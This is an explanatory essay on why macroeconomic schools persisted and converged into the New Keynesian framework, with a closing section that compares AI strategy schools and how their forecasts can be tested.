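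Nobody can check what Sargent would have written about a hypothetical Keynesian. Whatever he felt about Lucas, he published evidence that Lucas's result breaks down, so if loyalty did any harm here, it was only to his wording.

The rest of Romer's evidence consists of stories. A friend of Lucas, furious about one of Romer's criticisms, told Romer "you are killing Bob." Some economists who agreed with Romer in private advised him not to say so in public. Prescott reportedly taught his students at Minnesota that postal economics mattered more than monetary economics for understanding the economy. These stories make it plausible that economists who criticized the leaders suffered socially for it, but they don't show how often deference changed a referee's report or a hiring decision.

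In *Thoughts on "The Trouble with Macroeconomics"*, Kocherlakota called the focus on three men "extremely misleading." He could think of several lines of research that had flourished without their support, and at times despite their active opposition. The three had also pushed their own work in directions that the mainstream ignored. He blamed the way economists think about research. They see it as posing a question and giving a fairly precise answer, so they prize "machines," models that many scholars can use to answer many questions, such as a standard real-business-cycle model or the basic three-equation New Keynesian model. The slower work of finding out how people actually form expectations is rewarded less.

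Kocherlakota offered no measurements, but his account, unlike Romer's, explains why New Keynesians copied Prescott's type of model even though they had no reason to defer to him. In a related argument about careers, Chatelain and Ralf say that a theory with many parameters allows endless variations, each of which can become an article, while supporters of a simple theory soon have nothing new to publish. If they are right, economists have a reason to prefer models that the data can't pin down, even if they defer to no one.

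A school also needs recruits. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists in France and Belgium developed a theory in which prices are fixed and people can't always buy or sell as much as they want. Chatelain and Ralf write that these economists found no allies among macroeconomists based in the United States. The theory's researchers and their students then moved to other subjects or retired.

### What graduate students believed

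In 1985 Klamer and Colander surveyed 212 graduate students at six leading American economics departments and recorded conversations with students at Chicago, Columbia, Harvard and MIT. Views at Chicago and MIT differed sharply. Well over half of the Chicago students considered the assumption of rational expectations very important, while almost none at MIT did. A large majority at Chicago agreed that inflation is primarily a monetary phenomenon, but few at MIT did. Klamer and Colander titled their chapter on the Chicago students "Commitment and Loyalty" and the one on Harvard "Diversity and Skepticism."

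The students surveyed also rated what helps a student succeed. Only 3 percent rated a thorough knowledge of the economy very important, and 68 percent called it unimportant. About two thirds rated being good at solving problems very important. Students who think this way have little reason to check a professor's model against the economy.

These answers don't prove that the departments produced the differences, because students who already trusted markets were more likely to apply to Chicago and accept its offer. To separate teaching from selection, researchers would have to survey the same students on arrival and again when they left, or compare students who chose Chicago with those who chose MIT among people admitted to both.

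If training did divide the students, the division was not permanent. Colander (2005), in *The Making of an Economist Redux*, repeated the survey at seven top programs and found that the programs differed less than before. They had also become more empirical and less mathematical. About half the students still thought knowing the economy was unimportant for success.

### How much leading economists disagree

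Economists had long contrasted "freshwater" departments near the Great Lakes, such as Chicago and Minnesota, with "saltwater" ones near the coasts, such as Harvard, MIT and Berkeley. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, looked for such camps among 41 prominent economists from seven departments. The University of Chicago's business school had asked these economists about 80 statements on public policy. Only 6 percent of the 2,834 responses opposed the consensus.

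That figure depends on a generous definition of consensus. One statement was that the Federal Reserve's new policies in 2011 would raise growth by at least 1 percent in 2012. Of the panel, 41 percent were uncertain, 37 percent disagreed and 17 percent strongly disagreed. Gordon and Dahl counted this as a consensus because nobody agreed. When they treated "uncertain" as a separate answer, 30 percent of all responses differed from the most common one.

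On questions with a large academic literature, panel members were 8 percentage points less likely to reject the consensus than on questions with none, and 25 points less likely to be uncertain. Economists seem to fall back on their prior beliefs mainly when there is little research to go on. Panel members who had PhDs from the same university, or who were current colleagues, were no more likely to agree with each other than with anyone else. Those with Chicago PhDs were more confident than those with Berkeley PhDs, by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, but those with MIT PhDs were almost as confident, at 1.3 points above Berkeley.

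This is good evidence against a general freshwater–saltwater divide among elite economists in 2011 and 2012, but much weaker evidence about the macroeconomic schools. The statements were about current policy, such as taxes, the debt ceiling and natural gas, and an economist can respond to them without deciding whether technology shocks cause recessions. The panel also started more than a decade after real-business-cycle and New Keynesian economists began using the same kind of model.

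The blog post *An Amazing Consensus among Economists*, whose title is sarcastic, argues that 41 selected professors can't represent the whole profession. It cites a broader survey in which only 49.3 percent of economics professors opposed a higher minimum wage, and the Democratic and Republican voters among them often answered quite differently.

### Politics in published research

Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, used American campaign contribution records and signatures on economists' petitions, rather than a survey, to classify 2,471 economists with published research as left-leaning or right-leaning. They then trained a computer program to predict an economist's politics from the phrases in his or her academic papers. Given one economist from each side, the best version of the program correctly picked the more right-leaning one 72 percent of the time,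 compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

Some of this reflects what people choose to study. Articles by left-leaning economists contained "child care" and "minimum wage" more often, while right-leaning ones wrote more about "rent seeking" and "stock returns." So Jelveh and colleagues also predicted economists' leanings within each topic, since a phrase's meaning can vary by topic. "Transaction cost" was associated with right-leaning economists in research on labor discrimination, but with left-leaning ones in research on macroeconomic policy. The predictions became slightly more accurate, so field of study can't be the whole explanation.

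Jelveh and colleagues also reanalyzed the panel studied by Gordon and Dahl, who had marked some answers as typical of Chicago's free-market economics. They knew the politics of 20 panel members. In their simplest comparison of answers to the same question, leaving out members who took no side, a right-leaning member had about 5.4 times the odds of giving the free-market answer. If a left-leaning member gave that answer half the time, a right-leaning one would give it about 84 percent of the time. Gordon and Dahl had found no camps on these questions, but their test looked for any kind of grouping and did not use what they knew about which party some members had worked for in Washington. A test for one particular pattern can detect a weaker effect. The size of the effect Jelveh and colleagues found is very uncertain, though. When they added controls such as gender and PhD university, the coefficient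 became more than 18 times as large, which is implausible and suggests that 20 people are too few for so many controls.

Politics also goes together with what economists find. In several areas, including minimum wages, job training and unions, the estimates of predicted left-leaning authors favored more intervention than those of predicted right-leaning authors. Taxes on high incomes show how much this could matter. In a standard formula, the tax rate that raises the most money from top earners is

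1/(1 + *ae*),

where *a* describes how incomes are spread at the top and *e* is the percentage by which taxable income rises when people keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar. If *a* is 1.5, an *e* of 0.2 gives a rate of 77 percent and an *e* of 0.44 gives 60 percent. Jelveh and colleagues found that the best tax rate fell from 77 to 60 percent between the most left-wing and the most right-wing authors' estimates.

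They describe this only as a correlation. Political views may affect which sample or method an economist trusts, but an economist who keeps finding that taxes discourage work may also become more conservative, and the two groups may study different countries or periods. Most of the estimates also come from microeconomics. Macroeconomists are probably at least as political, since their schools gave opposite advice about government and their data left them more room to choose, but they were not tested separately.

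### Famous names and dead stars

An experiment can show which way causation runs for at least one mechanism. In *Who Said or What Said?*, Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang (2019) showed statements by prominent economists to 2,425 economists in 19 countries. For each participant, they randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream author, to someone outside the mainstream, or to no one. Replacing the mainstream name with the other one lowered average agreement by about 7 percent, and removing the name lowered it by about 11 percent. Yet 82 percent of the participants said that one should judge a statement only by its content.

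Javdani and Chang interpret this as bias, based partly on ideology and partly on authority. The evidence for authority bias seems stronger. If economists were simply hostile to people outside the mainstream, they should have agreed least with statements attributed to those people, but they agreed least with statements that had no named author. Giving an expert some credit is also sensible when a short quotation leaves out the supporting argument. Still, participants' reactions varied with their politics, and those who specialized in the topic were influenced by the names about as much as those who didn't. The experiment supports the first step of Romer's account, in which respect for a person affects how others judge a claim, but it only measured agreement with statements in an online survey, which is very different from building a career on someone's model.

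Romer's account also implies that a leader's presence keeps rivals out. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019), looked for this effect in the life sciences. It compared the fields of 452 eminent researchers who died while still active with similar fields whose eminent researchers lived. After such a death, the researcher's collaborators published about 20 percent fewer papers in the field, and everyone else published about 8 percent more. Many of the additional papers came from newcomers, drew on different earlier research, and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

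Few of the stars could have blocked rivals through grants or journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away by choice, perhaps because they did not want to challenge the star. After a star's death, outsiders also entered the field less when the star's former collaborators were a close group or controlled important resources. This pattern resembles what Romer describes, but the evidence for it is far better than his stories.

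The study of biologists is not evidence about economists, however. A biologist depends on a laboratory and large grants, while a macroeconomist can start work on a rival theory with a computer. Macroeconomics has also had too few leaders for anyone to repeat the study's method, and one of them, Milton Friedman, fits its findings poorly. Strict monetarism lost most of its influence in the 1980s, long before he died in 2006.

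### Central banks as employers

Employers can influence a field without changing anyone's mind. If they hire only people who do one kind of research, students will choose their dissertations accordingly.

Chatelain and Ralf suggest that central banks' hiring may have "killed" real-business-cycle theory. The Federal Reserve and other central banks offer a large share of the jobs for PhDs in monetary macroeconomics, and they could hardly keep hiring researchers whose models implied that central banks had no useful work to do. New Keynesian models kept much of the real-business-cycle method but gave interest rate policy a useful role, so they suited these employers better. The same pressure would now help to keep New Keynesian economics in place.

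Chatelain and Ralf present this as a possibility and offer no hiring data. One difficulty is that at least one part of the Federal Reserve supported work on the theory, since the Minneapolis Fed employed Prescott and published his reply to Summers. The dates also conflict with part of the argument. Chatelain and Ralf place the agreement between real-business-cycle and New Keynesian modelers in 1992–97, but the European Central Bank didn't open until 1998. European hiring therefore can't have brought the two groups together, though it may have helped the combined model spread.

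A proper test of whether central banks hired by doctrine would need the job applications of macroeconomists from the 1980s and 1990s. If they did, candidates whose models left no role for monetary policy should have received fewer central bank offers than candidates with similar publications and references whose models gave it a large role, and the gap should have been smaller at universities. The opening of the European Central Bank could serve as a natural experiment because it suddenly created jobs for monetary economists. If employer demand matters, dissertations in nearby departments should have moved toward New Keynesian models soon afterward and faster than elsewhere. If the evidence persuaded people instead, students who never wanted to work at a central bank should have switched at about the same time.

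*Fifty Shades of QE* (2021), by Brian Fabo and colleagues, comes closest to such a test. It compares 54 studies of quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys large amounts of bonds with newly created money. Studies by central bank researchers reported larger effects on output and inflation than studies by academics did, and central bank researchers who found larger effects on output later had better careers. This is what we would expect if employers reward research that makes their policies look effective. There are other possible explanations, since central banks may have had better data, and good researchers may both find larger effects and win promotion. Even so, the findings give Chatelain and Ralf's suggestion more support than they gave it themselves.

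### Whether the critics describe a field that still exists

Ricardo Reis thought the critics were attacking a caricature. In *Is Something Really Wrong with Macroeconomics?* (2018), he described the work of young macroeconomists whom the *Review of Economic Studies* had chosen for its annual tour of European universities. They studied a wide range of questions, often with detailed data on households or firms, and their work bore little resemblance to what the critics described. He would have expected much more uniform research if established leaders had set its direction.

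Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Mathias Trabandt made a similar case for the models themselves in *On DSGE Models* (2018). They acknowledged that models from before the crisis had paid too little attention to the financial system. Since then, modelers had added troubled banks, interest rates stuck near zero and households with very different incomes. They complained that critics such as Joseph Stiglitz ignored these additions. An earlier draft called people who dislike DSGE models "dilettantes," an example of the sharp line Smolin described between the group and other experts. The three economists removed the word before publication.

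Both replies weaken Romer's claim that evidence had stopped mattering, since modelers did respond to the financial crisis. But the crisis was hard to ignore. Romer's main technical complaint was that modelers were careless about their assumptions, and a field can take up new topics without becoming more careful. Reis also looked at a few young economists whom senior ones had picked as the best of their generation, a poor sample for learning what happens to young researchers who offend their seniors. Christiano and Eichenbaum had helped to build the models they defended. The two sides were also partly describing different periods. Romer's examples mostly involve the generation that rose to prominence in the 1970s, while his opponents described research from after 2008. Deference could have done harm in the first period and faded by the second.

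### Which mechanisms have evidence behind them

The effect of a famous name on economists' judgment is modest, but it is the best established of these mechanisms because Javdani and Chang assigned the names at random. The link between politics and research findings is also well documented, although nobody has shown which causes which. Students at different departments clearly held different beliefs in the 1980s, and either teaching or self-selection could explain the difference. Azoulay and his co-authors have good evidence from the life sciences, but not from other fields, that a star can discourage newcomers.

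Romer's broader claim, that deference replaced facts as the way macroeconomists coordinate their research, remains a conjecture. The idea that central banks ended real-business-cycle theory is also a conjecture, although the research on quantitative easing makes it more plausible that central banks influence what their economists find. No one has estimated how much longer any school lasted because of its teachers, friends, politics or employers than it would have on the evidence alone.

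## How far the schools have converged

The mechanisms described so far help to explain why the four schools lasted for decades, but several of the schools are now gone. Chatelain and Ralf suggest judging whether a theory is alive by whether a professor today would agree to supervise a dissertation based on it. They think monetarism and real-business-cycle theory both fail this test. They also claim, without giving a count, that no PhD hired by a central bank for monetary research since about 2000 still refers to Friedman's monetarism. Most macroeconomists now work in one framework, usually called New Keynesian, and many of the old disagreements continue inside it.

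### The merger

In 1986 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research network, began publishing an annual volume on macroeconomics. One of its first two articles added money to a real-business-cycle model. In the other, Blanchard and Summers used a simple model, not derived from optimizing behavior, to argue that a fall in demand can raise unemployment for many years. According to Blanchard, every general-equilibrium model in the volume since the mid-2000s has looked like a DSGE model.

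Chatelain and Ralf trace the change to an agreement among a few researchers between 1992 and 1997. Robert King, a real-business-cycle economist, accepted Calvo's version of sticky prices, and the New Keynesians Julio Rotemberg, Michael Woodford and Jordi Galí accepted persistent technology shocks, including negative ones. Each group had rejected the other's assumption for ten to fifteen years. King and Marvin Goodfriend named the result in *The New Neoclassical Synthesis and the Role of Monetary Policy* (1997).

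The simplest version has three equations. Let x be the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds what it would be if all prices were flexible. Let i be the central bank's interest rate, and let r be the real interest rate that would keep the gap at zero. Leaving out discounting, and with an inflation target of 2 percent and a normal value of 2 percent for r, the equations are

x(t) = expected x(t+1) − *b*[i(t) − expected π(t+1) − r(t)],

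π(t) = expected π(t+1) + *k*x(t),

i(t) = 4 + 1.5[π(t) − 2] + 0.5x(t).

In the first equation, households spend less today when the real interest rate is high. The second is a Phillips curve, in which *k* is larger when firms change their prices more often. The third is Taylor's rule for the central bank.

Suppose people become nervous and want to save more, so that r drops from 2 to 0 for one period, and everyone expects the next period to be normal. If *b* is 1 and *k* is 0.1, the central bank cuts its rate from 4 to 3.2 percent, inflation falls to 1.9 percent, and output falls 1.2 percent below its flexible-price level, which is a Keynesian recession. If *k* is 10 instead, output falls by only 0.1 percent and inflation falls to 0.8 percent, so the economy behaves almost like a real-business-cycle model. Cutting the rate to 2 percent would prevent the output gap in both cases. Part of the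 old quarrel between the schools has therefore become a disagreement about the size of *k*.

Woodford (2008), in *Convergence in Macroeconomics*, described what each side had won and lost. The table combines his account with Chatelain and Ralf's.

| School | What the common framework kept | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Keynesian | Changes in demand move output; economists estimate models and use them for policy advice | Equations only loosely based on theory; the belief that supply follows a smooth trend |
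| Monetarist | Central banks can control inflation and are responsible for it | Targets for money growth |
| New classical and real-business-cycle | Optimizing households and firms; expectations that respond to policy; technology shocks | Flexible prices as the standard case; the claim that monetary policy can't stabilize output |
| Early New Keynesian | Sticky prices and wages; firms with market power | The habit of studying each imperfection separately; the refusal to include technology shocks |

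The monetarists won the argument about who controls inflation, but the quantity of money, their main subject, has dropped out of models such as Smets-Wouters, which has a rule for the interest rate instead. The new classical economists won on method, but Woodford points out that Lucas and Sargent concluded too early that the Keynesian models could not be improved. He sees modern DSGE models as their direct descendants.

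Economists who agreed on the form of a model could still disagree widely about its contents. Woodford cites two leading models of the American economy. In one, technology shocks account for 28 percent of the variance of output over the business cycle. In the other, the Smets-Wouters model, they account for about half of the variance of errors in forecasting output ten quarters ahead. The measures differ slightly, but the shared framework does not settle whether technology causes recessions.

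Its supporters also know that parts of it are false. In *The State of Macro*, Blanchard (2008) called the first two equations "patently false." The first leaves out investment and relies on consumers responding to interest rates in a way that is hard to find in the data. The second makes inflation depend only on the future. In 2025 Blanchard said that the three-equation model describes the economy no better than IS-LM, and he still organizes his undergraduate textbook around IS-LM. He values the newer model as a base to which researchers can add parts, such as households that spend all their income or people who don't look far ahead.

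### Blanchard's survey

For the NBER volume's fortieth anniversary, Blanchard asked 50 researchers who had been central to the field whether it had converged. Of the 27 who replied, 17 said that economists had largely converged on methods and the main mechanisms for explaining fluctuations, six said they had not, and four took no stand. Twenty-four said that nominal rigidities are essential for explaining fluctuations, and three said they are not. Seventeen thought the field was converging in the right direction, and six did not.

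The answer on nominal rigidities would have been hard to imagine in 1986, when Prescott's followers had removed them from the model. But several who said yes were unenthusiastic. One called nominal rigidities "a crutch" that almost everyone uses. Another said that demand and monetary policy clearly matter, and that economists know of no other way to make them matter in a model.

The respondents were most doubtful about causes. One thought economists were more divided than ever about whether productivity, demand or risk drives fluctuations. Another wrote, "I do not think there is much that is persuasively identified." The abstract of the published version nevertheless lists main mechanisms among the things economists have converged on. Its evidence is that they accept a wide range of shocks to both demand and supply. This agreement is weak, because someone who thinks demand causes 90 percent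 of recessions and someone who thinks it causes 10 percent can both share it.

Blanchard chose the researchers himself, all from what he considered a wide mainstream, and most were members of NBER programs. The share of those asked who saw convergence could be anywhere from 34 percent, if none of the 23 who didn't answer saw it, to 80 percent, if all of them did. Blanchard thought the replies were representative, but he gave no comparison of those who replied with those who didn't.

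A survey of the mainstream also can't show whether its members agree because they are right. One respondent called much of the convergence "an unfortunate stale echo chamber," and another compared the field to physics in the late nineteenth century, just before relativity and quantum theory. Blanchard pointed out that none of his respondents had argued for a fundamentally different approach, but he conceded that this may reflect whom he had asked.

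He then argued that macroeconomics may now be a mature science. He took eight criteria from an AI chatbot and scored the field 7.5 out of 8, with full marks on everything except predictive power, which he rated "LIMITED." This scoring counts the existence of journals and professional societies as much as successful prediction. Conversable Economist's *Is Macroeconomics a Mature Science?* (2025) sets a more demanding standard by comparing economists with weather forecasters, whose four-day forecasts are now as accurate as their one-day forecasts were 30 years ago. The forecasting record of the macroeconomic schools shows no comparable improvement.

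### Facts or a bargain

In 2008, Blanchard explained the merger by saying that "facts do not go away" and that they had forced imperfections back into the standard model. For example, when consumers become more optimistic, they buy more and output rises, whereas in a competitive economy with flexible prices, they should buy more and work less. Stock prices also react strongly when the Federal Reserve unexpectedly changes its rate by a quarter of a percentage point, which is hard to explain if monetary policy affects only the prices of goods.

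Chatelain and Ralf argue from the timing that evidence did not settle the dispute. The figures for output, unemployment and interest rates under Volcker were available by the end of 1982, and anyone could see in a supermarket that prices are sticky. If these facts were enough to settle it, the real-business-cycle school should never have become influential, since Kydland and Prescott published their model that same year. Chatelain and Ralf conclude that leaders of the two groups struck a bargain.

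The objection is strong, but it leaves out later evidence against neutrality, such as Mussa's 1986 study of exchange rates and the Romers' first set of dates, from 1989. The contents of the agreement still look more like a bargain. If economists had chosen the common model's contents on evidence alone, they would have added sticky prices and dropped large quarterly technology shocks. Blanchard wrote in 2008 that such shocks fly "in the face of reason," because new technology spreads slowly. Economists kept the shocks, along with a theory of consumer spending that he considered false.

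Woodford offers another reason for the delay. In the early 1980s, the only fully consistent models of a whole economy that economists understood well assumed perfect competition. An economist who wanted to include sticky prices had to give up either consistency or a complete model. Later work showed how to build a complete, consistent model with sticky prices, so a real-business-cycle theorist could accept them without giving up optimizing households. This may explain part of the delay, but Chatelain and Ralf point out that the merged model required no new mathematics, and Calvo had published his pricing equation in 1983.

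The most plausible reading is that evidence showed the real-business-cycle theorists which assumption to give up, while New Keynesians accepted technology shocks as their side of a bargain, since the evidence didn't require them to. Central banks' demand for usable models may also have helped the merged framework spread.

In 2008, Blanchard organized a conference session on convergence to check whether he was "totally delusional." Woodford's paper came from that session. So did a paper by Chari, Kehoe and McGrattan, who agreed that macroeconomists had largely converged on method but argued that the leading New Keynesian model was unfit for policy advice.

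### The inflation of 2021–23

The next large test came after the merger. American consumer prices rose by 9.1 percent in the year to June 2022, the fastest increase in four decades, but by 3.0 percent in the following year. Unemployment was 3.6 percent in both June 2022 and June 2023.

Between March 2020 and March 2021, the US government passed relief packages worth $2.2 trillion, $0.9 trillion and $1.9 trillion. Together they cost about four and a half times as much as the 2009 stimulus as a share of the economy, according to *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2025), by Blanchard and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. The paper is the most influential account of the inflation that followed.

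Early in 2021, economists disagreed about whether the stimulus would cause high inflation. Optimists relied on two of the explanations for the missing disinflation, a flat Phillips curve and anchored expectations. Pessimists, including Blanchard and Summers, warned that a stimulus this large could make the Phillips curve steeper and dislodge expectations. In March 2021, Federal Reserve policymakers expected inflation on their preferred index to be 2.4 percent that year and 2.0 percent the next. It was nearly 6 percent in each year.

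The pessimists were right that inflation would rise but only partly right about the cause. Both sides had looked for trouble mainly in the labor market, where a shortage of workers would push up wages and then prices. Bernanke and Blanchard tested this using a small model with separate equations for wages, prices given wages, and short-run and long-run inflation expectations. The price equation includes food and energy prices and a measure of shortages based on Google searches. They estimated the equations and calculated how inflation would have moved if each cause alone had departed from normal. Most of the surge came from shocks to prices given wages. Tight labor markets contributed little at first, but their effect lasted longer.

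The model separates goods markets from labor markets, not supply from demand, though many readers took its results as a victory for the supply explanation. Bernanke and Blanchard wrote that the high commodity prices partly reflected strong demand. Shortages can also come from either supply or demand. Suppose car makers normally sell 100 cars a week and could make 110. If relief payments raise demand to 110, prices don't change. If a lack of computer chips cuts capacity to 100 and demand stays the same, prices don't change either. If both happen, ten buyers go without and prices jump. Removing either the payments or the chip problem would have prevented the car shortage, so an economist can honestly attribute the whole price increase to demand or to supply.

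Dynan and Wilcox come close to this view in *The COVID era inflation surge* (2026). They conclude that inflation in the United States came from excess demand combined with supply that could not expand much, and that the causes differed between economies. The euro area had less fiscal stimulus, but its inflation was 10.6 percent in October 2022, largely because of energy.

Others still assign most of the blame to one side. Beckworth and Horan (2025), in *How Much Did Macroeconomic Policy Matter?*, argue that aggregate demand explains the bulk of American inflation. Sumner (2026), in *Fiscal shocks, inflation and the Lucas Critique*, agrees, because total spending in dollars rose by about 12 percent during 2021 and 7 percent during 2022, compared with about 4 percent a year in the 2010s. If supply had been the only problem and spending had stayed on its old path, higher prices would have meant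 lower output, and the country would have had a recession. This is a good argument that policy allowed the inflation, but it doesn't show that policy was a mistake, since holding spending down while energy and car prices were jumping would have put people out of work.

Federal Reserve staff reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2025. Using a simple Phillips curve, they attributed the 2021–22 inflation surge mainly to cost-push factors such as supply shortages, though they added that economists were still debating how much each cause mattered.

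The two sides can disagree for so long partly because their models can produce the same figures. If the Phillips curve is flat, a boom adds little to inflation, and supply shocks must explain the rest. If the curve becomes steep when firms are short of capacity, the boom can explain most of the inflation. As with the missing disinflation, data on inflation and unemployment alone won't distinguish these accounts. *Why did Inflation Rise and Fall in 2021-24?* (Reis, 2026) therefore uses data on what people in the United States, the euro area and Britain expected inflation to be.

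John Cochrane and other supporters of the fiscal theory of the price level argue that if the government adds to its debt and people don't expect higher taxes or lower spending later, prices rise until the real value of the debt matches what people expect the government to repay. American public debt was about $17 trillion before the pandemic, and the relief packages added about $5 trillion. On this theory, prices had to rise by 22/17 − 1, or 29 percent, if people expected none of the addition to be repaid, and by 13 percent if they expected half to be repaid. Consumer prices rose by about 14 percent between January 2021 and January 2023. The theory also implies that such inflation ends by itself once prices have adjusted, which fits what happened. But nobody measured in 2021 what share people expected the government to repay, so a supporter can choose the share that fits.

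Lorenzoni (2025), in *What Caused U.S. Postpandemic Inflation?*, added fiscal policy to Bernanke and Blanchard's model and estimated that it contributed 2.4 percentage points of inflation between early 2020 and early 2025. He also calculated confidence intervals for the original model and found that inflation's estimated responses were generally not statistically different from zero. This is one study in a small journal, but if it is right, the familiar charts dividing inflation among its causes look much more precise than they are.

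Thomas Ferguson and Servaas Storm reject the idea that relief payments to ordinary people caused the inflation. According to The Intercept (2023), they argue that the government had paid out almost 90 percent of the relief by June 2021, but inflation did not pick up until the second half of the year. The timing is weaker evidence for them than this suggests, because consumer prices had already risen by 5.4 percent in the year to June 2021, and households could save their payments and spend them later.

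The optimists had failed to predict the rise in inflation, and the pessimists then overestimated how much unemployment would rise as inflation fell. In June 2022 Summers said that containing inflation would take five years of unemployment above 5 percent, or one year at 10 percent. The next month, he, Blanchard and Alex Domash argued from earlier business cycles that job vacancies could not fall far without a large rise in unemployment. Andrew Figura and Christopher Waller of the Federal Reserve replied that, because vacancies were unusually high, they could fall a long way while unemployment rose by only about a percentage point. By June 2024 vacancies had fallen by about a third from their peak, and unemployment was 4.1 percent.

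That exchange met more of the conditions for a decisive test than most disputes between the schools did. Both sides used the same theory of the labor market and published different predictions in advance about something statisticians measure every month. The answer came within two years. It settled one question about the labor market, but not whether demand or supply had caused the inflation.

The small job losses in this disinflation may not be a general rule either. According to Econlib's *The Sacrifice Ratio Puzzle*, inflation caused by temporary supply problems can fade almost without job losses if people's expectations stay anchored. The article warns that the Federal Reserve could not count on repeating this in 2026, when tariffs and other factors had pushed inflation above target and the labor market was already weakening.

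### Who remains outside

Several schools never joined the merger. Post-Keynesians reject the assumption that flexible prices would be enough to return markets to full employment, and they stress uncertainty and the conflict between workers and firms over income. Storm, who works in this tradition, describes research like Bernanke and Blanchard's as "the art of maintaining the New Keynesian paradigm" in *Bernanke and Blanchard's Obsession with the Wage-Price Spiral*. Supporters of modern monetary theory hold that a government borrowing in its own currency can run out of real resources but not of money. Austrian economists blame recessions on earlier credit booms that led firms into bad investments, and Marxian economists focus on profits and class.

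Sumner and Beckworth are closer to the mainstream. They have kept the monetarists' belief in the power of central banks but want them to target total spending instead of the quantity of money. Some statisticians also accept few of the framework's assumptions, and prefer to start from patterns in the data and use those to choose a theory.

Blanchard defends the mainstream by arguing that its critics have not agreed on an alternative. He adds that the mainstream has absorbed some of their ideas, above all Hyman Minsky's argument that long periods of calm encourage risky borrowing. Minsky began making that argument decades before the 2008 crisis, but most macroeconomists took it up only afterward.

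## What AI strategy schools dispute and what forecasts have tested

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as sharply as macroeconomists once did about recessions. An AI strategy school is a group that shares a view of how advanced AI will develop and what governments and developers should do about it. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost all the mental work people do, and superintelligence, which would far surpass people. The schools are a few years old, but forecasters have already scored some of the predictions behind them.

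### Four positions

People who want to halt or slow development of the most capable AI systems think companies may build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. They worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and called for an international ban. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to postpone superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open about their work, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

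A school that wants to keep a careful developer or country ahead shares much of this forecast, but expects someone to build superintelligence anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated researchers could then make a decade of progress in a year or less. He thought the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, so he wanted the United States to protect its laboratories from spies, stay ahead of China and eventually bring the work under government control. The AI company Anthropic made a commercial version of the argument in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), saying that some safety research requires access to the most capable models.

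The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compared AI to electricity and the internet. Organizations take decades to rebuild their work around a new technology, so a sudden jump in what AI can do in a laboratory need not change the economy suddenly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that they expect barriers to deployment to matter more than capability. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, and they oppose restricting AI to a few trusted companies.

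Others want AI development to be faster or more open. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI would raise living standards and that companies should build it as fast as they can. Mark Zuckerberg claimed in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that freely available models are safer because many people can inspect them, and that they prevent power from being concentrated in a few companies. His company, Meta, stood to gain from this policy.

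Some schools agree on one question and disagree on another. Aschenbrenner and the AI Futures Project make similar forecasts but give nearly opposite advice about racing. Zuckerberg and the AI Futures Project both want to spread power more widely, but only the AI Futures Project wants to slow research. Openness and speed can also conflict with staying ahead, since a rival can copy a published model. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for aims that the schools share. They argue that people will benefit from AI only if they keep real control over their lives and rival powers remain stable enough to make that possible.

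### Which claims anyone can score

| Claim | What would answer it | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI will reach a certain score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems | The published score | Often within a few years |
| AI will automate AI research by a given year | Evidence from AI companies, if people agree on a definition | Around that year |
| AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 | The catastrophe, or its absence | Up to 2100 |
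| Slowing development makes a catastrophe less likely | A comparison with a world that did not slow down | Never directly |

If governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and no catastrophe follows, the outcome will be compatible with three different claims. People who favored the delay will say it worked, Kapoor and Narayanan can say the danger was exaggerated, and Andreessen can say the delay caused deaths that AI would have prevented.

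Forecasts with near deadlines can also be hard to test. Experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent, and reaching 2030 without one would count heavily against the experts. But the risks are probably related, so the chance could be lower. The estimates also assume that nobody adds new safeguards, so an expert could credit new safeguards if no catastrophe occurred. The definition of catastrophe includes the collapse of democratic norms as well as more than $100 billion in damage, so a critic could dispute whether a given political change counts.

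Aschenbrenner's predictions are the same mixture. A two-year scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026), which shares its title with his essay, lists AGI by 2027 and a formal government project as open, and the intelligence explosion and decisive advantage as pending. His case for racing depends mostly on the pending claims.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, and two were experts in a relevant field. The concerned group consisted of AI safety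 researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued online and held one-on-one video calls. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year.

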